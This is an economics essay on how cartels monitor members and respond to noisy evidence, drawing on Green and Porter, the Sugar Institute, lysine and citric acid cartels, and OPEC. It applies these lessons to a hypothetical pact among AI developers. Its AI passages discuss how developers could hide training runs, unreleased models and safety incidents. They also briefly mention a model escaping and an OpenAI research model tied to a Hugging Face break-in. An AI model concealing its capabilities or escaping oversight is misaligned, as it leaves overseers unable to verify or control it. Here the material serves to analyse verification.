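AI developers also lose customers to one another when a rival releases a better model, and some of the figures are public. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies and can switch between them by changing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used its weekly figures to follow models from February 2024 to October 2026. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within about 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took four fifths of the lost share.

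The timing of a loss is much less informative. In the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, an existing model's share fell by about 23% on average. In the rare four-week periods without such a release nearby, it fell by about 21%. Ordinary losses are so large that a company can't tell from a bad month who took its customers. Its own new model may even have taken them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three quarters of its revenue share within four weeks of its successor's release, though other companies also released comparable models in those weeks.

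The market also has a lot of new business, which Stigler thought firms could not police without pooling their figures. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that some successful models, including Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, drew no immediate business away from others. A developer can also lose market share while its sales grow. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US developers accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their use was still rising, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

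OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, and its data do not cover the developers' own consumer apps. Market share among those apps depends on the measure. ChatGPT had 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). In April it had 76.85% of the traffic that chatbots refer to other websites, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026), which linked ChatGPT's decline partly to the "QuitGPT" movement. Losing users to a protest does not show whether a company's rivals are keeping an AI pact.

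Better data would not remove the main difficulty, which is that a model still in training, or one used only internally, is hidden from rivals and has no customers. The research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release, could not have shown up in anyone's sales. If a company took computing power away from its customers to run such a model, its market share might even fall while it was cheating. When a rival does release a stronger model, a developer has no need to infer this from lost customers, because it can read the announcement and test the model itself.

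Customers eventually notice secret progress if the company releases the result, but by then the company has its lead. Even a sudden jump in capability would not prove that it had cheated. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a company's underlying capability, which grows continuously, from its released capability, which stays fixed between releases. Each release takes evaluation, safety work and other effort, so even a company that isn't cheating will hold back small improvements until they add up to a worthwhile release.

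Stigler briefly considered agreements on matters other than price. He expected collusion to be harder when firms have no clear common policy to agree on, as with "directions of research". He also thought that firms could police advertising or product quality, which leave visible traces, more easily than prices, but that other forms of competition would be hard to detect. A limit on internal AI research would be hard to agree on and hard to police, since developers would have to settle how to measure progress and then find a way to observe it before release.

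## Noisy evidence, false alarms and price wars

Stigler's tests sometimes point to an innocent firm, so a cartel has to decide how to respond to unreliable evidence. In Green and Porter's model, the cartel responds with a price war of fixed length and then goes back to cooperating. These price wars break out even though every member keeps the agreement.

### The trigger price

Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides privately how much to produce, and all of them see one market price, which depends on their total output and on the strength of demand. Nobody can observe demand directly, so a low price may mean that a firm has overproduced or that customers bought less than usual. The firms follow a simple rule:

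1. Each firm starts by producing its agreed share of a restricted total.
2. As long as the market price stays at or above an agreed *trigger price*, they all continue.
3. When the price falls below the trigger, they all produce as much as they would without an agreement. They do this for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
4. They then return to restricted output until the price next falls below the trigger.

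A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the cartel has chosen the trigger price and the length of the war well, the added risk outweighs the gain, and no firm overproduces. The firms know one another's costs, so each can work out that the others have no reason to cheat. When the price falls below the trigger, they therefore all know that weak demand caused it, but they fight the price war anyway.

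Joining the price war is rational for each firm even if it believes nobody cheated, because the others are producing at the competitive level and a firm that cut its output alone would only lose sales. The cartel as a whole also has to carry out its threat against members it believes to be innocent. If the firms regularly agreed to overlook low prices that were nobody's fault, overproduction would no longer carry a penalty, and each of them would start to overproduce.

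Green and Porter's model changed how economists read price data. In the model, a stable, working cartel produces prices that collapse, stay low and then recover without any obvious change in costs or demand. Economists had usually taken this pattern to mean that a cartel was falling apart and re-forming, and some argued that the authorities need not step in because competition was already breaking up the cartel.

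### What false alarms cost

A simplified version, in which firms earn nothing during a price war, shows how much profit a cartel loses by using price wars to deter cheating. Let π be a firm's profit in a period of cooperation and δ its discount factor. The chance of an alarm is α if everyone complies and α′ if one firm cheats. A war lasts T periods, and V is the present value of belonging to the cartel.

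1. A firm that complies earns π now. With probability 1 − α there is no alarm, and next period its membership is worth V again. With probability α it first has to sit through T periods without profit. So V = π + δ(1 − α)V + αδ·δᵀV.
2. Solving for V gives **V = π/(1 − δ + αδ(1 − δᵀ))**.
3. A firm that cheats for one period gains an extra g but raises the chance of an alarm by α′ − α. An alarm costs it (1 − δᵀ)V, starting next period.
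4. Cheating therefore does not pay when **g ≤ δ(α′ − α)(1 − δᵀ)V**.

Suppose that π is 1 a month, δ is 0.95, and a price war lasts 12 months. The chance of an alarm is 5% in an honest month and 30% in a month when someone cheats. V is then about 13.9, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms. False alarms therefore reduce the cartel's value by three tenths, even though no member ever cheats. In return, the threat of a price war deters any cheating that would gain a firm up to about 1.5 months' profit. On average, 20 months of cooperation precede each 12-month war, so the cartel is at war three eighths of the time.

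A longer war deters more, but it also leaves less to protect:

| Length of price war | Value of membership (V) | Largest gain deterred | Share of months at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17.6 | 0.6 | 13% |
| 6 months | 16.0 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 12 months | 13.9 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 24 months | 12.0 | 2.0 | 55% |
| Permanent | 10.3 | 2.4 | All months after the first alarm |

In the harshest version of the repeated game, a cheater among four equal firms gained three months' profit for each month of cheating. With this evidence and this trigger, no price war would be long enough to deter cheating.

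The cartel can also lower the trigger. If the noise in the price follows a bell curve, a trigger low enough to cut false alarms to 1% a month also cuts the chance of catching a cheater from 30% to about 11%. The remaining alarms are better evidence, because cheating now makes an alarm eleven times as likely, up from six times under the old trigger. If the lower trigger sets off a permanent price war, V is about 16.8 and the cartel deters gains from cheating of up to about 1.7, both higher than with the 12-month wars. Rare, severe punishments can therefore cost the cartel less profit than frequent, mild ones, provided that the members really would give up cooperation for good over one bad month.

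A third possibility is to ask less of the members. Green and Porter note that a cartel maximizing its profits under these conditions charges less than the monopoly price even in good times. Restricting output a little less reduces the temptation to cheat, so shorter or rarer price wars are enough to deter it.

The model assumes an industry where conditions are stable over time and all the firms see the same evidence. That evidence must be imperfect, which rules out markets where buyers open sealed bids in public or where firms have accurate, up-to-date figures on market shares. Output must also be the only thing firms decide, so a cartel that suspects one member cannot punish it without hurting the rest. Green and Porter called these assumptions "quite restrictive", but thought that one real cartel came close to meeting them.

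### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

That cartel was the Joint Executive Committee, the group of American railroads that Rotemberg and Saloner also studied. Its records make it especially useful to economists. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had alternated between cooperation and competition.

A fall in rates does not by itself show that a price war has begun, because rates also fall when costs or demand do. Porter therefore estimated demand and pricing together, allowed the railroads' pricing to switch between cooperation and price war, and sorted the weeks into the two groups that best explained the data. He tested and rejected the alternative that the railroads had behaved the same way throughout and only costs and demand had changed. In the cooperative weeks, rates were about two thirds higher than in the price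 wars and the railroads carried about a third less grain.

Green and Porter illustrated their theory with numbers close to these estimates. In their example, firms that see weekly prices have a 2.5% chance of an alarm in each week of cooperation, and each war lasts ten weeks. A war then breaks out about once a year, and wars take up a fifth of the time. They also pointed out that the method may count the week that sets off a war as part of the war, because the price is low even though the firms are still cooperating. Only about one week in fifty is affected, but if all of them were misclassified, they would make up a tenth of the supposed war weeks and could seriously distort the estimates.

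The railroads' switches between two kinds of conduct do not establish why they switched. A cartel that collapsed because members cheated, and then re-formed, would also leave two sets of prices. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for causes in the same cartel. He compared Green and Porter's explanation with Rotemberg and Saloner's, in which booms tempt firms to cheat, and also examined whether railroads had given secret discounts. Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's model, so proof of secret discounts would favour the older view that price wars respond to actual cheating. Ellison had to modify both theories to apply them, and his estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's.

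Other researchers have found causes that the railroads could foresee. Every year, once the ice melted, ships on the Great Lakes took much of the grain traffic. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, used a model to show that a cartel expecting such a loss cannot hold the monopoly price even while the lakes are frozen, because its members have less future profit to protect. This is a milder form of the last-round problem. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used grain prices in Chicago and New York, including prices for future delivery, to work out what shipping rates traders expected. They let the railroads' profit margins vary with the expected seasons, instead of assuming one margin for cooperation and another for price wars.

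Debt may also have contributed to the railroad cartel's breakdowns. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the railroads, which had borrowed heavily, with the express companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel never broke down. A firm struggling with its debts may put more weight on cash today and less on future cartel profits, which amounts to a lower discount factor. But a comparison of two cartels cannot separate the effect of debt from that of their other differences.

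These explanations fit Green and Porter's theory less well than they may seem to. In the model, a price war caused by hidden bad luck is unavoidable, but a cartel that can see cheap lake shipping pushing rates down can lower the trigger to allow for it. The railroads also had better evidence than the theory assumes. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that the committee collected figures on each member's share of the traffic. There is therefore strong evidence that cooperation alternated with price wars, but only moderate evidence that false alarms caused the wars, and it comes from one cartel over less than seven years.

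### How often to look

When evidence is noisy, members may be better off waiting for it than receiving it as soon and as often as possible, even though earlier detection always helps in the repeated game without noise.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compared the effects of lowering the interest rate, shortening the time before partners can change their actions, and reporting results to them sooner. When partners can see exactly what the others do, all three changes help cooperation equally. When the evidence is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder if interest rates are already low.

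A delay can help. For example, suppose firms have a monthly δ of 0.99 and each could gain one month's profit by cheating for a month. As before, the chance of a bad result is 5% in an honest month and 30% in a month with cheating. If the firms see the result every month, price wars of a little over five months are enough to deter cheating, and false alarms cost the firms 20% of their profit.

Now suppose the firms see no results until two months have passed, and start a price war only if both months' results are bad. If no one cheats, this happens 0.25% of the time. If a firm cheats in one of the two months, the chance rises sixfold, to 1.5%. The average cost of false alarms falls to 10% of profit, because the threat of one price war now deters cheating in two months instead of one.

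Because wars are so unlikely, each must be very severe to deter cheating, and in this example it would last almost 20 years. Waiting three months before each review would require a punishment larger than the value of the cartel. The firms must also be unable to see the first month's result early. If they knew it was good, they could all cheat safely during the second month, because no war could follow at the end of it.

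In 2007 Sannikov and Skrzypacz carried the argument to its limit. They proved that two firms selling the same product cannot sustain any collusion if three things are true:

- New information arrives as a continuous, noisy stream, without sudden events.
- The firms can react to it very quickly.
- The evidence depends only on the firms' total output, so it cannot show which of them overproduced.

The reason is that shortening the time between decisions weakens the evidence of cheating as well as the temptation to cheat. A firm that can cheat for only a day gains about a thirtieth of what it would gain in a month, but one day's prices are much noisier than a month's average. To deter cheating for even this small gain, the firms have to treat ordinary fluctuations as grounds for a price war every day.

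If the noise follows a bell curve and the punishment and other numbers are the same as in the last example, the expected number of false alarms rises from 0.05 a month with one review to about 0.12 with four and about 0.38 with thirty. The false alarms cost the members 20% of their profit with one review and about 47% with four. With thirty, they cost more than the members earn by cooperating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that once the firms react quickly enough, even harsher punishments within fixed limits cannot save the cartel.

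The two firms cannot rely on the monthly average price to judge each other if they see daily prices as the month goes on. After two weeks of high prices, a firm can overproduce with little risk of pushing the average below the trigger. If prices have been low instead, the firms must cut output to prevent a price war, and each would rather leave part of the cut to the other. Both expect this from the start, so both overproduce from the first day.

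In one of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's examples, an equal share of the monopoly profit would be worth 12.5% more to a firm than competition. If the firms can change their output 100 times a year, collusion adds at most 1.5%. The firms can't sustain collusion even when the price makes it obvious whether they are colluding. If each firm could secretly choose how fast to react, each would choose to react as fast as possible, and the cartel would collapse.

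The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Collusion becomes possible again if the news arrives late, if an independent agency publishes an industry survey at fixed intervals, or if the evidence separates one firm's conduct from another's. Producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, turned to monthly reports of each company's output after they failed to police a target price. Drawing on the work of Pearce and colleagues, Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that when the evidence is a sudden event, some cooperation can survive quick reactions if the event is bad news, meaning that cheating makes it more likely. If the event is good news, meaning that cheating makes it less likely, the only sign of cheating is that nothing has happened, which over a short time is almost no evidence.

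Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated output game with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly should make collusion easier when players can see each other's output, but with noisy prices that advantage disappeared.

### When a developer's model improves unexpectedly

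Suppose several AI developers have agreed to limit the computing power they use for training, and one of them then presents a model that scores far higher on tests than anyone expected. The developer may have broken the limit, or its researchers may have found a way to get more capability from the same computing power. Or the model may be no better than expected and the scores wrong, for example because its training data included the test questions.

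If the others excuse every jump that comes with a plausible story about a discovery, a cheater will tell the same story. If they treat every jump as a breach, they will punish good research and give developers a reason to hide discoveries or hold back on tests. Green and Porter's firms face the same choice when they see a low price, but weak demand gives no firm an advantage over the others. An honest discovery does put its owner ahead, so rivals may want to abandon the pact even when they are sure nobody has broken it.

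Whether a jump in capability is a false alarm therefore depends on what the pact limits. If the pact sets a ceiling on capability, a discovery that takes a model above the ceiling is a breach, whatever the developer intended, and only a measurement error would be a false alarm. If the pact limits computing power, the discovery is permitted, and the jump is only a noisy signal of how much computing power the developer used. Outsiders can judge compliance with a capability ceiling more easily, but the ceiling requires a developer to hold back an advance that it made within the rules.

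False alarms would also do more harm than in a price cartel if developers responded to them by racing, because racing endangers outsiders. With the 12-month punishment phases and 5% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, a pact would spend three eighths of its time racing even if no developer cheated. That rate is for the group as a whole, not for each developer watched separately. The rare but permanent breakdown that works well in theory for a cartel would be worse still, since a single unlucky measurement could end the pact for good.

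Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, AI developers can investigate a suspected breach before deciding whether to punish anyone, because a model's test results can be traced to one company. Retesting with new questions would expose most measurement errors. If the improvement came from a real discovery, someone else should be able to reproduce it within the limit. A breach should leave traces in the records of computing use. But an innocent developer would have to reveal its most valuable secret to clear its name, and it would be far more willing to show the evidence to an outside evaluator bound to confidentiality than to its competitors.

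The impossibility result does not apply directly to evidence of this kind. It would matter more for a pact that relied on industry-wide signals, such as the price of renting AI chips. That price could rise because one developer was secretly training a large model, but it also changes for many other reasons, and monitors could not tell from the price which developer was responsible.

The case for waiting is also weaker for AI. In the two-month example, a cheater gained a fixed amount each month, so the cartel lost little by postponing its judgment. A developer's secret lead could become permanent while the other parties wait. Retesting a suspicious result reduces false alarms and may take days instead of the months it could take to get several more results.

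## Cartel members reporting their sales to one another

Cartel members can avoid much of the guesswork about prices and lost customers by telling one another how much they have sold, and many cartels have done this. But a member that has cheated will also want to lie in its report. Some cartels left enough records to show how they dealt with this problem.

### The Sugar Institute

In 1927 American cane sugar refiners could make far more sugar than they could sell, and they competed through secret discounts to favoured customers. In January 1928 fourteen of the fifteen refiners formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. Genesove and Mullin (1999) reconstructed its workings in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, largely from candid notes that one refinery's vice president wrote for a few colleagues. The Institute's code required refiners to announce their prices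 publicly and forbade secret discounts, but the Institute never fixed prices, quotas or market shares. Within a year the refiners' markup, as a share of the price, had doubled.

The refiners sent the Institute weekly figures on production, deliveries and stocks. The staff replaced each company's name with a code letter and returned only totals. A refiner could then work out its market share, and an unexplained fall in that share suggested that somebody was discounting.

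Sales figures would have revealed more than deliveries, because they showed at once who was winning business. Refiners announced price rises a day in advance, so customers rushed to order at the old price and collected their sugar over the following weeks. But American Sugar, which had a quarter of the market, refused to report its sales, and its president said they were nobody else's business. As the largest refiner it had the most to reveal, and it probably had the least to learn because it sold in so many places. Three others then stopped reporting too. The Institute tried giving the sales totals only to refiners that supplied their own figures, which worked for a while. By May 1930 only four southern refiners were still reporting, so few that the total had begun to reveal each one's business to the others, and the Institute gave up.

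The Institute's secretary had wanted sales figures partly to prevent false alarms. In March 1929 the head of California & Hawaiian, the refiner still outside the Institute, suspected that his company had lost orders because its eastern competitors were lax. He said he would probably cut his price if his company's share turned out too small. The secretary answered that sales statistics would rule out any such "imaginary grievance".

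Nobody ever audited the refiners' production, delivery or sales reports. Outside accountants checked only the stocks that refiners kept in distant markets. Yet Genesove and Mullin found just one case of deliberate misreporting. They suggest that lying was difficult because a false report had to match both the refiners' raw sugar purchases, which others could observe, and what brokers and customers said. Some executives may also have been willing to withhold a figure but not to invent one.

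The exception concerned contracts with A&P, a large grocery chain. Refiners were supposed to make customers collect their sugar within thirty days, and they reported any contracts for which a customer had not yet given delivery instructions. In January 1930 National, the second-largest refiner, found out that others were accepting delivery instructions that A&P meant to cancel later, and reporting those contracts as settled. National announced that it would stop reporting its own contracts. American Sugar and another refiner admitted what they had done. A week later National agreed to resume reporting on the understanding that everyone would report honestly, and no refiner started a price war.

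The Institute also hired outside firms to investigate complaints about brokers and warehouses. It had first used one of its own employees, but a refiner whose customer he had investigated called him biased and barred him from its offices. At the regular meetings, an accused refiner could explain itself before its rivals acted. In a 2001 article, the same two economists concluded that refiners did cheat on the code but that cheating provoked only limited retaliation. In Green and Porter's theory, by contrast, nobody cheats and price wars break out anyway.

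The refiners thought the Institute was too weak. When New Deal legislation let them propose a government-backed code in 1933, they asked for the power to audit any member's books and demand any relevant report. Under their proposal, violators would have owed damages and could have lost their licence to operate. The secretary of agriculture rejected the code because it did too little for consumers. The refiners dissolved the Institute after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936.

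### Paying for sales above the quota

The producers of lysine went further than the refiners by agreeing on quotas. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe a cartel of five companies that lasted from the early 1990s until mid-1995. Its worldwide quotas for 1992 were 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto, 48,000 for Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), 37,000 for Kyowa, 20,500 for Sewon and 6,000 for Cheil. The companies telephoned or mailed their sales figures to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who prepared monthly "scorecards" and distributed them at quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less, which gave them some of the profit from its extra sales. These purchases attracted little attention because competing producers often bought from one another.

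The cartel largely succeeded even though some members lied about their sales. Cheil later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, almost 5% of its 1992 quota, although one of its own people kept the scorecards. An internal memo gave instructions to hide 1,000 tons in "Thailand internal business".

The citric acid cartel, which ran over much the same years, checked its reports more carefully. Its five members set their market shares according to their average sales over the previous three years. Each month they reported to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, who read the combined figures back to them by telephone. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports. A company that exceeded its share one year had to buy from the others the next. In November 1991, for example, the members decided that Haarmann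 & Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it appears to have done so. Production stayed very close to the plan. The vitamins cartel compared market shares with quotas every quarter, and *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) lists it among the cartels whose members submitted to direct audits.

Such audits were not typical, and Harrington and Skrzypacz knew of no purely American cartel that had used an outside auditor. Paying for excess sales is a much older practice. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

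It is hard to say how common false reports were. Investigators compared the carbonless paper cartel's reports with its members' real sales and found that they matched. But most false reports come to light only if somebody confesses or keeps a memo about them, so the known cases are a minimum.

### Why a member might report truthfully

A company that must pay for its sales has a reason to hide some of them. Harrington and Skrzypacz showed how a cartel can overcome this even if its members see only their own prices and sales. In their model, the following happens every month:

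1. Each firm sets its price in secret and learns how much it has sold.
2. All the firms report their sales at the same time.
3. Each pays an amount z for every ton it reports, and the other firms divide the payment equally.
4. The cartel may then break down for good. The lower the total of the reports, the likelier this is.

Suppose there are five firms and z is $40. A firm that takes a ton of sales from a rival pays $40 and loses the $10 it would have received had the rival made the sale. Taking the ton therefore costs it $50, or z × n/(n − 1), where n is the number of firms. Every firm sets its price as if each ton cost $50 more to produce, and none has a reason to undercut the resulting high price.

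That deals with secret discounts, but a firm can still save $40 for every ton it doesn't report. It gains nothing by underreporting if the expected loss from a breakdown is at least as large as this saving, which is when **δ(V − V₀)Δ ≥ z**. Here V − V₀ is the present value of how much more a firm earns in the cartel than by competing, and Δ is how much one unreported ton raises the chance of a breakdown.

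If customers buy 50,000 tons in an average month, each firm sells 10,000. In the simplest version of the model, the price rises by the full $50, so collusion adds $500,000 to each firm's monthly profit. If customers never buy more than 60,000 tons in a month and δ is 0.99, the cartel needs a 4% chance of breaking down in an average month to keep firms reporting honestly, and membership is worth $10 million more to each firm than competing. A firm that hides 1,000 tons saves $40,000 but raises the chance of a breakdown by about 0.4 percentage points, which lowers its expected profit by the same amount.

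If the firms could trust one another's reports, membership would be worth $50 million. The risk of a breakdown keeps the reports honest, but it also eliminates four fifths of the gain, even though nobody lies. In general, the share lost is (n − 1)(M − μ)/μ, where μ is average demand and M is maximum demand.

Share of the gain from collusion lost in keeping reports honest:

| Number of firms | Maximum demand 5% above average | 10% above | 20% above |
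|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | The scheme fails |

The loss arises because low total reported sales may mean that someone is lying or that customers bought less. If the firms knew total demand, they would know someone had lied whenever reported sales fell short of it. The threat of a price war could then deter lying without the firms ever having to fight one.

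A firm might instead exaggerate its sales to make a breakdown less likely. In the model, the other firms become suspicious if total reported sales exceed the maximum possible demand. They could also ask for invoices, which can prove that the reported sales took place. Hidden sales are harder to rule out, because no document can prove that a firm made no other sales.

The payments in the model match the historical record well. The breakdown rule is more speculative, because cartels rarely seem to have discussed what would end them. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume members understood that refusing to pay or submitting implausible sales figures would put the cartel at risk.

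Sales reports can help a cartel even if no payments depend on them. In a model that Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna published in 2016, firms detect cheating by checking whether their reports agree. Suppose two firms charge the same price, and demand is equally likely to be strong or weak each month. Both sell well when demand is strong and badly when it is weak, so if they honestly report whether the month was good or bad, their reports agree, say, 95% of the time. A firm that secretly discounts sells well almost every month. It can no longer infer from its own sales what kind of month its rival has had, so it does not know which report would match, and the two firms' reports may agree only 60% of the time.

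A disagreement is then eight times as likely when someone cheats. A firm that looked only at its own sales would learn much less, because it has a bad month half the time even when nobody cheats. Awaya and Krishna proved that, under some conditions, firms can come close to perfect collusion only if they talk.

Checking whether firms' reports match works only if the firms report without first seeing each other's figures. In the citric acid cartel, Hoffmann-La Roche added its own figure after collecting the other four. If the members had relied on this check, Hoffmann-La Roche could have cheated and then reported a figure that matched the others.

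### AC-Treuhand and the liability of auditors

Cartel members that do not trust one another with their figures can give them to an outsider. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, collected market data for industry associations, compiled the statistics and audited members' figures at their premises, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators* (2015). Its clients included two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics, one running from 1987 to 2000 and the other from 1991 to 2000. The producers paid AC-Treuhand to host regular meetings in Zurich, where it gave them sales data and monitored whether they kept their agreements, according to PYMNTS's *Brussels Court of Justice rules against cartel facilitators*.

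In 2009 the European Commission fined the companies involved €173 million. AC-Treuhand's part was €348,000, according to K&L Gates' *CJEU Sends Clear Warning to "Cartel Facilitators"*. The consultancy appealed, arguing that it sold no heat stabilisers and so could not belong to a cartel in that market. The advocate general, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union before they rule, also thought it should not be liable. The court upheld the fine in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), and Norton Rose Fulbright (2015) called it unusual for the judges to disagree with the advocate general. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015) stressed that AC-Treuhand's service contract with the producers was itself an illegal agreement.

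The sum was small, though larger than the symbolic fine the consultancy had received in an earlier case about organic peroxides (Noerr, *European Court of Justice landmark ruling establishing liability of cartel facilitator*). But the ruling means that anyone who monitors an agreement between competitors in Europe, as the evaluators of an AI pact would, first has to ask whether the agreement is lawful.

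### When open figures help a cartel and when they help a cheat

The Danish competition authority once did part of a cartel's monitoring by accident. Makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave most customers confidential discounts, averaging more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish the actual prices individual plants charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It expected builders to use the figures to shop around, pushing prices down. Instead, average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

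Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, looked for other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But it remained below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the plants had produced over 50% more while using only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices had barely changed, and cement had become cheaper. The average price of all grades of concrete rose much less than the prices of the two grades whose prices were published, which also points to publication as the cause.

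The regional pattern fits as well. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the plants competing for local customers, and firms' prices there moved closer together. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. But the Aarhus region made up about 70% of the national index, so the headline increase mostly reflects what six plants did. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that list prices and actual prices had moved closer only because actual prices had gone up.

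Other cartels hid their members' figures from one another. In Italy, makers of isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed round a calculator and each entered its own sales, so that they all saw only the total. Producers of copper plumbing tubes at first shared each company's sales by country. From 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau that returned only totals, even though their cartel was better organised by then. These groups were already breaking the law, so they are unlikely to have done this to please the authorities.

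Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation is that detailed figures help members detect cheating and set the most profitable prices, but also show a member when and where it would gain most by cheating. Suppose a cartel gives each member its own home market. One member could earn 20 by invading a rival's market in a month of strong demand and 5 in a weak month, and being caught would cost it 15. If the two kinds of month are equally likely and it can't tell which one it is in, it expects to earn 12.5 and stays at home. If the rival's sales figures reveal a strong month, it invades.

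Members lose little by hiding their sales figures if each can tell without them that another firm is selling in its own market. Until at least 1995, for instance, copper tubes had to carry a separate certification label for each country, which made imports easy to spot. The concrete makers around Aarhus, by contrast, served the same builders and could not see one another's discounts until the authority published them.

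There is little historical evidence for this theory. Three of the four cartels known to have relied heavily on pooled figures also divided up home markets, compared with ten of twenty others. This difference is small and could easily be due to chance. Members may also have hidden their figures only because they would not have reported them otherwise. American Sugar refused to share its sales, which suggests that this reluctance was real.

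### What AI developers could misreport

An AI pact might require reports on computing power, the capabilities of unreleased models and safety incidents. Computing power is the easiest to check because chips and electricity, like raw sugar, come from suppliers that keep their own records. If the pact covered all the large buyers, the chips they reported should add up to roughly what the chipmakers had delivered. A shortfall would justify inspecting every member, since it would not show which one had underreported.

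A developer can much more easily misreport how it uses its chips. It could record a secret training run as work for customers, much as Ajinomoto disguised lysine sales as internal business in Thailand. It could also submit an older model for testing and leave its best one out of the report. Evaluators can examine any model they are shown, but no document from the developer can prove that it has no others.

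Incidents are even harder to monitor through self-reports, because a developer that reports one risks punishment it could avoid by staying silent, unless someone else notices, as Hugging Face did. If a model escapes without harming anyone outside the company, there may be no outside witness.

Compensation could remove some of the gain from exceeding a limit on computing power, but it would also give developers a reason to hide how much they used, so it would need good outside records. It could not make up for a lasting lead. If allowances were based on developers' past computing power, following the citric acid cartel's way of setting shares, developers would have a reason to expand their computing power, or exaggerate it, before the pact began.

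An AI pact also could not safely copy the rule that cooperation breaks down after a suspicious total, because a breakdown would mean a race. A suspicious total should lead to an audit instead. Developers would have more reason to tell the truth if the penalty for a false report were much larger than the penalty for an admitted breach. A developer that discovers its own breach late must be able to admit it without losing more than it would by keeping quiet.

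Like American Sugar, the leading developer might refuse to share its figures, since it would have the most to reveal and perhaps the least to learn. Detailed reports could also help a developer cheat. If it learned that a rival's training run had failed, for example, it would know that secretly speeding up its own work was now more likely than at other times to give it a decisive lead. Giving developers only totals, or a finding on whether each company had complied, would reduce both problems. But AI developers have no home markets where they would notice a rival's sales, so someone still has to see the detailed figures that they keep from one another.

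## How OPEC counts its members' oil and answers overproduction

OPEC is less secretive than the sugar refiners or the lysine producers were. Its member states restrict output openly, and independent firms estimate each one's monthly production. An oil minister usually knows within weeks which other members have exceeded their quotas. Even so, most members have kept exceeding them since OPEC introduced quotas in 1982.

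Since 2016 OPEC has coordinated its output with other exporters, including Russia and Kazakhstan, in a wider alliance called OPEC+.

### From capacity to quota

A quota starts from a baseline, an agreed figure for how much a country can produce. When ministers decide on a cut, each country subtracts its share from its baseline and may pump the rest. If the cut is 10%, every extra 100,000 barrels a day in the baseline lets a country pump another 90,000. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was $90.84 a barrel in late November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). At that price, the extra barrels would bring in about $3 billion a year before costs.

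With so much money at stake, countries dispute their figures and sometimes leave OPEC over them. Angola left in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had requested, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025).

In November 2025 ministers agreed to let outside consultants estimate each country's capacity, which the trade weekly MEES (2025) called historic. Capacity means the average crude output a country could reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance. According to Argus Media, a US firm would assess most members and a non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. Iran's figure would be its average output from August to October 2026. Ministers approved that formula three months before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and applying it would have meant counting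 wartime output as capacity.

The Saudi energy minister said that the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream" (exploration and production). But a country that builds capacity to earn a larger quota also gains the means to exceed it. In a study of OPEC from 2000 to 2012, Ibrahim found that spare capacity was the main driver of cheating.

The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq and Kazakhstan both objected that their figures were too low, according to Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. Iraq was reportedly seeking a quota of 5.9 million, a million more than the consultants thought it could produce (Reuters, *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership*, 2026).

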